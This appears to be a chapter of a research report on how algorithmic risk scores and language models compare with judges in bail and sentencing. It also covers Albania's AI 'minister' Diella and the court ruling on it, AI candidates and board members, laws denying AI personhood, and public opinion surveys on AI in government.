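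Later reviews confirmed this. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reviewed 136 studies on a wide range of subjects and found that formulas almost always equaled or beat human judgment. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two performed about equally, but formulas are much cheaper to use.

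Formulas predict well partly because they give the same answer whenever the facts are the same. Experts are less consistent, and vivid details that predict very little can sway them.

### The New York bail study

The best-known recent comparison is about bail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used the records of about 750,000 defendants who came before New York City judges between 2008 and 2013. The judges decided who could go home before trial and who had to stay in jail or find bail money. Under the law, they were supposed to consider little besides the risk of misconduct before trial, chiefly failing to return to court. An algorithm that predicts this risk therefore has much the same task as the judge.

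The researchers trained their algorithm on some of the cases and tested it on others. The algorithm combined many small decision trees, each correcting errors made by earlier ones. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judging, describes where the judges fell short. Judges released defendants with a 75% risk of misconduct nearly as often as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from all risk levels instead of starting with the riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk defendants accused of minor crimes and to treat low-risk defendants accused of serious ones as dangerous.

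In one simulation, using the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% with no increase in the number of people jailed. In another, it cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. It could do this while also reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, so the 24.7% figure is less dramatic than it sounds.

### The missing outcomes

All these estimates are limited because researchers can see only whether released defendants returned to court, not whether detained defendants would have. Suppose 1,000 people come before a court, and their records suggest that 600 are low-risk and 400 are high-risk. The judges release 700 of the 1,000.

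| Risk on paper | Released | Of these, missed court | Jailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 50 (10%) | 100 |
| High | 200 | 60 (30%) | 200 |

An algorithm could also release 700 people, but free the 100 low-risk defendants whom the judges jailed and jail 100 of the high-risk defendants whom the judges released. Jailing the high-risk defendants would prevent about 30 missed court dates. Nobody knows how many court dates the low-risk defendants would miss if freed, because they were in jail.

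If the defendants whom the judges jailed but the algorithm would release had behaved like other low-risk defendants, 10 of them would have missed court, and the total number of defendants missing court would have fallen from 110 to 90. But the judges may have jailed them for reasons that are not in the data, such as a remark about leaving the state. If 40 of them would have missed court, the total would have risen to 120. The court's records are the same in both cases, so they cannot show whether the algorithm would do better than the judges.

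Differences between judges can help estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Suppose the court assigns cases at random, and one lenient judge receives a similar group of defendants and releases all 600 who are low-risk. If 63 of them miss court, the 100 whom other judges would have jailed probably account for about 13 of those absences, and the swap is worth making. Kleinberg and colleagues relied on this kind of comparison. But even the most lenient judges in New York jailed some people, so the researchers had to try several assumptions about what those defendants would have done.

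The economist Ashesh Rambachan later reanalyzed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report his estimate that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing the judges' decisions with an algorithm's was clearly an improvement where the judges made such mistakes. Whether it was better to replace all of their decisions depended on how one weighed the harm of jailing people against the harm of letting some of them miss court.

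### What judges did with the scores

The New York study simulated an algorithm that made the decisions itself. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* explains that, in practice, nearly all jurisdictions with such tools use them only to advise judges, who frequently ignore the advice.

A 2011 Kentucky law went further than most by requiring judges to consider a risk score and to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless they gave a reason. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation, but it rose by only 4, from 63% to 67%. Megan Stevenson, a law professor and economist who studied the reform, found that judges at first changed how they set bail but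 then drifted back toward their old habits.

Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that offenders who scored just below the cutoff for a lenient recommendation received sentences about 23% shorter than those who scored just above it, so judges took the score into account. But fewer than half of the offenders whom the tool recommended for an alternative to prison or jail got one. The overall incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders did not change, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

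Judges might make better decisions if they overrode the scores less often. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared each judge in a large mid-Atlantic city with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so that a judge's overall strictness or leniency would not affect the comparison. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it would have, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

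The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and money problems, none of which the algorithm considered. The weaker judges gave more weight to factors such as race. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offense while on release.

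### Two randomized trials

Randomized trials offer cleaner evidence. From 2017 to 2019, judicial officers in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw scores and recommendations from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment in a random half of their bail hearings. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) found that seeing the assessment moved officers' decisions modestly toward its recommendations. Officers released 45% of defendants with a high score for new crime without cash bail when they saw the assessment, and 58% when they did not. But across all hearings, 28% of defendants whose officers saw the assessment went on to be involved in new criminal activity, compared with 27% of the other defendants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not differ significantly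 either.

Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The tool was not very good at telling risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County, and bail seemed to make little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave without cash bail but not with it. Even a perfect prediction of who will miss court is of limited use if the judge's decision doesn't affect whether they do.

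*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang, 2024) also used data from a randomized trial of a bail tool. It found that the tool's recommendations did not make judges' bail decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the risk score or a language model would have made them less accurate. This does not necessarily contradict the New York study, whose algorithm was more sophisticated than the scores most courts use.

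The second trial took place in four Utah counties, where judges set bail from a written file without hearing from anyone. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 9,855 cases from the trial. Judges were much harsher than the tool. When the tool recommended release without cash bail, judges agreed in about 20% of cases if they had not seen the recommendation and 28% if they had.

Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four groups: those who would not offend with or without cash bail, those who would offend only without it, those who would offend only with it, and those who would offend either way. An ordinary risk score treats defendants whom bail would stop the same as those who would offend regardless, because both would offend if released without bail. Whether the Utah judges did better with the tool depends on how much harm one thinks unnecessary cash bail does, and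 the tool looks better the greater that harm.

### Language models and judges

Besides producing a risk score, a language model can read a whole case file and write a judgment. In 2025 Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to US federal judges. Different versions of the case varied how sympathetic the defendant was and how strongly precedent supported him. The judges were influenced by sympathy and largely disregarded precedent, while GPT-4o did the opposite. Which of them judged better depends partly on whether judges should stick to the law or temper it with mercy.

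Models also disagree with one another much less than people do about the meaning of legal language, according to *Generative Gap Filling* (2026). Relying on models could make the law more predictable, but it could also lead every court to make the same mistake.

Other comparisons have been less favorable. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), several models, including GPT-4.1, took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They got 72% of the facts right, but less than 40% of their legal reasoning was correct, though some of their judgments might have looked professional to a layperson. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models were less swayed by prestige than people were, but more inclined to see victims as especially virtuous.

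Most of these tests used models well behind today's best, so those models' failures are weak evidence about current systems. Even with newer models, researchers can measure accuracy only where people agree on what counts as an error. A court can eventually check a prediction that a defendant will return for trial, but no later event can prove that four years was the right sentence.

### Loomis and Proposition 25

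Courts and voters have also had to decide how much power the scores should have. Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. A commercial tool called COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company that made it kept its method secret, and that a prediction based on groups of offenders violated his right to an individual sentence.

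In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence but limited how judges could use risk scores. Judges may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain scores must also warn judges about the tool's weaknesses, including concerns that it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk. The ruling leaves sentencing to a human judge, but it is hard to enforce because a judge who has seen a high score can nearly always find other reasons for a long sentence.

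Legislators have sometimes given risk scores more weight. *Judging Risk* describes how the First Step Act of 2018, a federal sentencing reform, relies on risk assessments to allocate prison programs and determine when prisoners are released.

In 2018 California passed a law to replace cash bail with risk assessments, under which most low-risk defendants would be released before trial and judges would decide the harder cases. Bail companies, which would have lost their business, collected enough signatures to force a referendum. In November 2020 about 56% of voters rejected the law, listed on the ballot as Proposition 25.

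The vote is weak evidence that Californians object to algorithms. Some voters probably wanted to keep cash bail, and others may have feared that more criminals would go free. But some opponents did object to the tools, including Human Rights Watch, which also opposed cash bail and argued that risk assessments would entrench racial bias.

### Obstacles that stronger AI could weaken

Distrust of algorithms is the simplest explanation for judges' resistance, but the experimental evidence for it is mixed. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst and two colleagues published in 2015, participants who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human. People seem to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a machine's, a tendency the researchers called algorithm aversion. However, later experiments by Jennifer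 Logg and others found that laypeople often followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm.

Aversion to algorithms only partly explains the judges' behavior. Judges in Virginia, Wisconsin and Utah all moved toward the recommendations, so they probably weren't rejecting algorithms outright. Virginia's judges appeared to use the scores less over time, but they may have had good reason, since the scores did not noticeably reduce reoffending. AI that made fewer mistakes would give people fewer reasons to lose trust, although a rare and bizarre error could still badly damage that trust.

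A better reason to override a formula is that it cannot take account of an unusual fact. Meehl gave the example of an equation that gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the movies tonight. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the equation. Meehl thought experts believed they had found such exceptions far too often, and the evidence on bail supports this. The best 10% of judges seem to recognize real exceptions, but most of the others would do better to follow the algorithm.

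Judges may also have little chance to discover unusual facts. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) notes that bail hearings last two to five minutes. An AI system could read every document in the file and ask the defendant follow-up questions. Imai and colleagues have already used a language model to analyze arresting officers' written statements, which the official risk score ignores. A system that detected unusual facts like the broken leg would remove most of the justification for this kind of override.

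More capable AI would probably predict misconduct better, but perhaps not by much. In the studies Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, pretrial tools gave a defendant who later misbehaved a higher risk score than one who did not about 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of these tools are simple formulas, and more sophisticated methods have not consistently beaten them when given the same few facts about age and criminal history. The model Stevenson and Doleac built for Virginia explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. Prediction at sentencing is also limited because much of what leads someone to commit a crime happens later.

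### Obstacles that would remain

Judges often have goals that the prediction leaves out. Young people reoffend more, so Virginia's risk assessment tool gave them higher scores, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had fully followed the tool, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants'. The actual increase was 4 points, because judges used their discretion to spare many of them. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict compliance would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

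An apparent prediction error may therefore be a deliberate choice. A more accurate forecast would not determine how much a defendant's youth should count. A legislature could decide that and have an AI system apply the decision. But it would have to say openly how much extra crime it would accept to keep a nineteen-year-old out of prison, and politicians may prefer to leave that to judges.

Fairness between groups raises a similar problem. Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group B. In each group, a tool flags 70% of the future reoffenders, and 70% of the people it flags do reoffend, so a flag is equally accurate for both groups. But the tool wrongly flags 15 of the 50 people in group A who will not reoffend (30%), and only 6 of the 80 in group B (7.5%).

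The dispute over COMPAS was about this kind of difference. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that the tool had wrongly labeled Black defendants as higher-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The tool's maker replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that no imperfect tool can satisfy both standards if the groups reoffend at different rates, except in highly unusual circumstances. Better predictions would reduce errors, but as long as any remained, someone would have to choose which kind of unfairness to accept. Human judges face the same conflict, though it is easier to overlook because nobody publishes their error rates.

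Professional self-interest is a harder explanation to test. Grove and Meehl thought that some experts resisted formulas because they feared for their jobs. But an advisory score does not threaten a judge's job, and California's chief justice supported replacing cash bail with risk assessments. Bail companies are the clearest case of self-interest, but they wanted to protect their income rather than judicial discretion. Judges might resist more if AI threatened to replace them, and a better system would be a greater threat.

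Legal doctrine explains why judges kept the final decision but not why they so often departed from the recommendations. *Loomis* prevents a score from determining a sentence in Wisconsin, and would do so even if the score were much more accurate. But no such rule made Kentucky's judges set money bail for low-risk defendants, since the legislature had told them not to unless they had a reason. Doctrine can also change, especially if courts come to think that a machine can give a defendant an individual hearing. Some of the resistance may reflect the value people place on having a human decide, but these cases can't show how much, because a human made the final decision in all of them.

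The wish to avoid blame may explain why Virginia's sentences for sex offenders fell after the state introduced a risk assessment tool that could only recommend harsher ones. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they suffer more for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have reoffended. A low risk score can protect a judge who chooses leniency, because the judge can point out that the tool agreed. Stevenson and Doleac call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after a prisoner whose crimes while on leave from a Massachusetts prison featured in attack ads during the 1988 presidential election.

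The economist Alex Albright found that recommendations affected Kentucky judges' decisions even when the underlying predictions stayed the same, as one would expect if judges wanted protection from blame as well as information. But that protection was evidently not enough for many of them. If a judge releases a defendant rated low-risk who then kills someone, voters are unlikely to excuse the judge because of a score few have heard of.

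A system that everyone knew to be more accurate than judges could reverse these incentives. If someone reoffended after release, the judge could easily defend having followed the system's advice but would have no excuse for having gone against it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no evidence so far that judges rely too heavily on risk scores, but those scores are not accurate enough to make disagreement look reckless. With a much better system, judges might be afraid to use the discretion the law still gave them.

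## Albania's virtual minister

Nobody proposed making the risk-scoring tool a judge, and the judges who overruled its scores kept their jobs. But in September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his new cabinet, with authority over public contracts. A year later, the country's Constitutional Court considered what Diella's title meant in law.

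### The announcement and the decrees

Diella, whose name means "sun", began in early 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The government developed it with Microsoft, and it had helped people with about a million inquiries and documents by September, according to Semini's *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (2025).

Rama unveiled his cabinet on September 11, after his Socialist Party had won a fourth consecutive election. He said Diella would make all decisions on public tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for government contracts. Corruption in public contracts has troubled Albania for decades, and Dawn quotes Rama's promise that this change would make tenders "100-percent corruption-free".

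Diella did not legally become a member of the cabinet. On September 12, President Bajram Begaj signed a decree appointing Rama prime minister, and its second article made him responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. A decree of September 15 appointed the other ministers and repeated that Rama had this responsibility. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that Diella was not among the cabinet's 16 members and that Article 100 of the constitution requires every member to be a natural person.

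### The speech in parliament

On September 18, Rama used part of his speaking time to show parliament a three-minute video of Diella. Koha's *“Diella” speaks in the Assembly* reports that he explained that the decree had made Diella one of his responsibilities. An avatar in traditional Albanian dress appeared on two large screens. According to the script, the constitution refers to duties and accountability and makes no mention "of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". Dawn's *‘Minister’ generated by AI addresses Albania’s legislature* reports that it was unclear who wrote those words.

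The speech described an office as a set of duties, open to anyone or anything that can perform them. But constitutions usually set qualifications as well. Albania's requires ministers to be eligible for election to parliament, and only adult citizens are eligible. Diella has no citizenship, as the speech acknowledged.

Opposition lawmakers banged on their tables, and the session ended after 25 minutes. They boycotted the vote on the cabinet's program, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament. Because the vote covered the whole program, it is not evidence that lawmakers accepted a machine as a minister. The opposition said the government would use Diella to hide corruption but did not explain how. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that the avatar was a distraction, because the opposition ended up debating it instead of the government's program.

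### What Diella is documented to do

A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real decision-making role. It was still answering simple questions on e-Albania, and Besmir Semanaj, an information technology specialist, called it "just a chatbot". The government had published nothing about Diella's training data, its code or the people supervising it.

The Constitutional Court later described Diella as an instrument for processing data in public procurement. That role is broader than answering questions on a website but much narrower than deciding all tenders. None of these accounts identifies a contract that Diella awarded.

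"Processing data" could cover very different jobs. In a tender, officials write the specifications, companies submit bids, someone scores them, and an official signs the award. A program that checks whether each bid includes the right certificates is only assisting, but one that ranks the bids may in effect choose the winner if the official always signs for the top-ranked company. Finding out which Diella does would require records of how often officials departed from its output and why.

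### The inquiry into the agency that built it

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which also runs the state's other digital services, built Diella. By early June 2026, anti-corruption prosecutors had put the agency's director and her deputy under house arrest, according to Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up*, which cites the Austrian newspaper Der Standard. Investigators suspect that tenders worth several million euros went to friendly companies after threats and illegal maneuvers drove out competitors. Rama has defended the agency, saying its work ended queues at government offices and reduced costs for families and businesses.

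These are allegations about the agency's contracts, not about anything Diella did. But if they are true, they show how little an impartial program might achieve. Suppose three companies would do a job for €8 million, €9 million and €10 million, and threats keep the two cheapest from bidding. The program would then award the contract for €10 million, because that would be the only bid. The state would pay €2 million too much, and the records would show a flawless procedure. The inquiry also gives more reason for the earlier worry about capture.

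The actress Anila Bisha has gone to court over the use of her face and voice for Diella, according to bne IntelliNews' *Albanian actor says government used her likeness for ‘AI minister’* (2026). She says she agreed to their use only in the e-Albania assistant. The government denies wrongdoing.

### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Thirty-nine lawmakers from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the two decrees that mentioned the virtual minister. According to JavaNews' *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026), they argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new ministerial structure and giving the prime minister a responsibility found in neither the constitution nor any statute. They also said he had bypassed the rules for appointing ministers. Separately from the legal case, the party objected that a machine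 cannot take responsibility for its choices.

The court rejected the request on October 8, 2026, and published its reasons on November 9. It considered three possible grounds for hearing the case, which Epoka e Re reproduces from its announcement, and found that none applied:

1. The court can review general rules for consistency with the constitution. These clauses were not general rules, because they applied only to one person, the prime minister.
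2. It can settle disputes between branches of government over their powers. The judges accepted that such a dispute need not depend on whether the institutions involved admit to it. But the 39 lawmakers could not bring one, because they had not shown that anyone had interfered with a power of their own.
3. It can decide whether a minister was eligible for office. Whatever the decrees called Diella, the court found no constitutional officeholder whose eligibility it could examine.

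On the third point, the court reasoned that Diella is a program without a body, legal capacity or rights of its own, so the rules on who may be a minister, and on which other posts a minister may not hold, do not apply to it (quoted at length in Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale*, 2026). The court added that Diella is not a ministry either, since it has no organization, property or legal responsibility of its own.

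The court acknowledged that the question was new. Its broader principle was that using a technological tool cannot create, transfer or replace public power. It derived this principle from the rule of law and the requirement that officials act within the law.

Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. Zëri reports that they would have struck down the clauses as incompatible with the constitution. They presumably also disagreed with the majority about jurisdiction, since the court would need the power to review the clauses before it could strike them down. They could have relied on the lawmakers' argument that a president cannot use a decree of appointment to give a prime minister new responsibilities. That argument would apply equally to responsibilities unrelated to AI.

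### A requirement that a machine cannot break

The ruling affirmed that public officeholders must be human but left the virtual minister in place, because it is a tool and holds no office, so the rules about who may hold office do not apply to it.

This can make a machine easier to install than an unqualified human. If Rama had made his seventeen-year-old nephew minister for public tenders, the court could have examined the appointment and found the nephew too young. When Rama gave the title to a program, the court had no appointment to examine.

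The comparison does seem unfair if Diella really has no power, as a defender of the majority could argue. The nephew would have received real powers, while Diella received none, and no court would have intervened either if Rama had merely called his nephew a minister at a party meeting and asked for his advice. But the court based its conclusion on Diella's legal status, which doesn't show who chooses the winning bid. The court's reasoning would be the same even if an official signed every recommendation unread.

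The broader principle might matter more in a later case, if a company lost a contract and could prove that no official had made the decision. The company could then argue that Diella had no power to make it. If an official had signed the award, the company would have to prove that the signature was a formality, a difficulty lawyers also raised about the SCHUFA credit scores. The company would also need access to records that the government has not published.

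The principle also does not clearly prevent parliament from giving legal force to a machine's decisions. The court held that *using* a tool cannot transfer public power. A statute similar to Britain's section 103, which lets a computer do a tax officer's work, would raise a different question, because the power would come from parliament. Such a statute might cover individual tender decisions, but making Diella a full member of the cabinet would probably require a constitutional amendment.

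The title may influence public opinion even if it has no legal effect. If a government keeps calling a program a minister, the idea may seem less strange. But people could also become more wary of the idea if they come to associate AI ministers with publicity stunts and a corruption scandal.

### Chatbot candidates and machine board members

Most other attempts to put machines in office have relied on a human to hold the position. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a qualified voter, and therefore a real person, could be a candidate. Miller met that condition, so local officials put him on the ballot under his own name. He received 327 of about 11,000 votes. In Britain's general election that year, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve" and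 promised to be guided by a system that collected voters' views. He won 179 votes.

These candidates openly proposed the kind of arrangement that Albania's decrees left unclear, in which the human would have held the office and the machine would have supplied the decisions. Election law does little to prevent such an arrangement, because elected politicians may take advice from anyone they like, but it also does little to enforce one. If Miller had become mayor, he could have ignored VIC from his first day, and voters who wanted the chatbot would have had no remedy until the next election.

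Two novelty campaigns are weak evidence that voters reject machines in office, because neither candidate had a major party behind him and early chatbots made many mistakes. They do show that novelty alone did not win many votes.

Governments have gone further with appointed bodies. The United Arab Emirates announced in June 2025 that a national AI system would join its cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. The system would have no vote, so the ministers would formally keep every decision. In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that an AI system, SKAI, would have a vote on its board. That is a larger step than Diella's title, because SKAI's vote could decide the outcome when the human directors are evenly split. But the board manages state-owned companies and does not govern citizens directly, and the state can replace its members.

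### Laws that write the requirement down

Some legislatures have responded to the prospect of more capable machines by denying them legal personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also cover animals and inanimate objects. Missouri's HB 1769 would exclude AI from the definition of a person. Ohio's HB 469, introduced in 2025, would also prevent AI systems from serving as company directors or officers.

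The three enacted laws do not mention public office, but they would make it hard for a machine to hold office wherever the law requires the officeholder to be a person. However, they would not have stopped Rama, because Albania's court held that Diella was not a person, and so found no officeholder whose eligibility it could review.

Other laws reserve particular decisions for humans, whatever the machine's status. Since 1978, France has prohibited courts from basing judgments of a person's behavior on automated personality profiles. Italy's much broader Law 132 of 2025 reserves to human judges every decision on interpreting the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. In public administration, it allows AI only to support a person who remains solely responsible for the decision. Virginia passed a narrower law in 2025 for criminal justice. It requires the responsible official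 to make decisions on matters such as bail, sentencing and parole, and prohibits basing them solely on an AI recommendation.

Laws of this kind are better aimed at substantive erosion, but violations are hard to prove. If Albania adopted Italy's rule for public administration, an official who signed Diella's ranking without reading the bids would be solely responsible for the award without having made the choice. The rule would be easier to enforce if officials also had to record their own reasons for choosing a bid before seeing Diella's ranking. That would slow every tender and give up some of the savings that make automation attractive.

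## What the public says about machines in public office

Edi Rama announced Diella's new role after the election, so Albanians had no chance to vote on it. In other countries, researchers have asked people whether they would let AI do the work of officials and politicians. The answers range from majority support to almost complete rejection, largely because the questions differ.

### The poll about members of parliament

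The most quoted figure, that 51% of Europeans would give seats in parliament to an algorithm, comes from *European Tech Insights 2021*, a survey by IE University in Spain. The question was how respondents would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI algorithm that would use respondents' data to "maximise your interests". They could answer that they were strongly or somewhat in favor or against, but there was no "don't know" option.

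In January 2021, IE University surveyed 2,769 adults in nine European countries, China and the United States about replacing legislators with algorithms. Support was 75% in China, 66% in Spain, 59% in Italy and 56% in Estonia. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reports opposition of 69% in the UK, 56% in the Netherlands and 54% in Germany. In the United States, 60% were opposed. The survey averaged about 250 people per country, so a national figure could easily be off by six percentage points, which makes the narrower majorities uncertain.

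The university's press release, *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, went further than the poll question, which did not mention robots or say how many seats the algorithm would get. IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* reports that in an earlier poll, in 2019, only a quarter of respondents preferred AI to make important decisions about running their country. That poll covered 2,500 adults in seven countries, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019). Support is unlikely to have doubled in two years, so the change in wording probably explains most of the difference.

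The 2021 poll also predates ChatGPT by almost two years, when few respondents had used anything like today's AI.

### Helping politicians or replacing them

More recent surveys separate the jobs that the 2021 question combined. In November 2024, Steven Pickering and two colleagues asked people in the UK and Japan to rate their support for four uses of AI from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely"). *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) reports the answers about parliament, and *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) reports those about officials' work. Each analysis covers just under 1,000 people in the UK and more than 2,100 in Japan.

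| Use of AI | UK average | Japan average |
|---|---|---|
| Simple routine tasks in public administration | 2.72 | 3.08 |
| Complex tasks in public administration | 2.23 | 2.75 |
| Helping members of parliament make better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| Making decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Support falls as the machine gains authority, and it is above the middle of the scale only for routine tasks in Japan. Nearly four in five British respondents chose the lowest option for the last use, and almost half chose it even for AI that only helps. The question about the last use said "AI or robots", which may have put some people off.

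Germans gave a similar ranking. *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* (König, 2023) reports a survey of 1,115 people about six uses, from routine paperwork to AI that competes in elections. Only routine administrative tasks scored above the midpoint. About 10% of respondents scored at the midpoint or higher on AI that replaces politicians. Americans seem no keener. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025. Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025) reports that 60% opposed any role for AI in decisions about how to govern the country. For weather forecasting, 74% thought it should have a role.

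König also examined whether people's ideas of democracy went with their views on AI. For administrative work and for advice to politicians, those ideas hardly mattered. The main predictor was how optimistic people were about AI in general. For machines that would replace politicians, general optimism mattered less than half as much, and ideas of democracy became important:

- People who valued pluralism and the chance to contest decisions were less supportive. So were populists, who want politics to carry out a single will of the people.
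- People who were content to leave politicians to sort things out among themselves were more supportive. So were people who thought politics should simply give citizens whatever they happen to want.
- People who wanted experts to find the best policies were neither more nor less supportive.

The last result is surprising, because critics often describe government by AI as an extreme form of rule by experts. The widespread support for rule by experts found in other surveys may therefore not predict support for machines. König's results suggest that people see the use of AI clerks as a question about technology and the use of AI politicians as a question about democracy, though these results are correlations from one country.

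Similarly, UK graduates were more favorable than non-graduates to AI that helps members of parliament, but less favorable to AI that decides for them.

### What people expect from governments that use AI

The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports the broadest recent survey, conducted in 2025 in the organization's member countries, most of them wealthy democracies. Respondents rated how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes. About 43% were confident that services would suit individual needs better, and 42% that costs would fall. Fewer were confident that humans would keep the final say in critical areas (37%), or that agencies would treat people fairly (35%), be open about how they use AI (34%) or protect personal information (32%).

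Thirty-five percent of respondents were not confident about any of the six, and 22% were confident about five or six. In Estonia, where a majority had welcomed an algorithm in parliament in 2021, more than 40% were not confident about any.

These answers reflect people's trust in government as much as their trust in machines. The best predictor of optimism was confidence that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately. One of the six outcomes is that humans keep control, so someone who opposes machine officeholders but trusts the government not to appoint any would count as more positive about AI.

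People who said they could explain AI to others were more optimistic than those who had only a general idea of it, and people unfamiliar with the term were the least optimistic. Knowing more about AI may make people more favorable toward it, but people who already like AI may also be more inclined to learn about it.

### Why the polls disagree

Distrust of politicians probably explains much of the 51%. In the same 2021 survey, only about a third of Europeans said they would rather have an AI than a civil servant decide on their welfare payments or visa. In Spain, 66% would give parliamentary seats to an algorithm, but 41% would let an AI decide on their welfare payments. If people simply preferred AI decision-makers, they should have been at least as willing to let one handle a welfare claim, which is a narrower job than legislating.

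Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021) quotes a similar reading from Oscar Jonsson, academic director of the university center that ran the survey, who pointed to a "decades long decline of belief in democracy as a form of governance". König points out that some respondents may have agreed only because they wanted a smaller parliament. When König's own questions left out that option, political discontent was only weakly linked to support for AI. People who are angry at politicians may want fewer of them without wanting AI to govern.

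Another difference is whether the machine gets some of the power or all of it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% of participants approved of giving AI 25% of the weight in decisions and politicians 75%. The AI's share could be decisive. Suppose the weights worked like votes and 60 of 100 politicians supported a bill. Their votes would be worth 45% of the total and their opponents' 30%. If the AI also opposed the bill, its 25% would bring the opposition to 55% and defeat it. The politicians could be sure of overruling the AI only if more than two-thirds of them agreed. Participants who approved may not have noticed how much power this would give the AI.

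Leaving out a "don't know" option can also inflate both support and opposition. In the OECD survey, as many as a quarter of respondents gave a neutral answer or said they did not know. If a quarter of the Europeans in the 2021 poll had no real opinion and split evenly when forced to choose, about 38% firmly supported the proposal.

Finally, people who favor machine politicians in answer to a hypothetical question may not vote for one. The chatbot candidates in Cheyenne and Brighton won few votes, and *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* describes a similar result in Tama, a suburb of Tokyo with about 150,000 people. Support for a candidate who promised an "AI mayor" there fell after the first attempt, to only 516 votes in 2022. Novelty candidates do badly for many reasons, but these results give no sign of a large hidden demand for machine politicians.

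### General opinion of AI

Americans' general views of AI are unfavorable to proposals to put machines in public office. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports that 40% of adults surveyed in June 2025 thought the growing use of AI would make people worse at making difficult decisions, while 19% thought it would make them better. For solving problems, 38% expected people to get worse and 29% expected them to improve. About half expected AI to weaken people's ability to think creatively and to form meaningful relationships.

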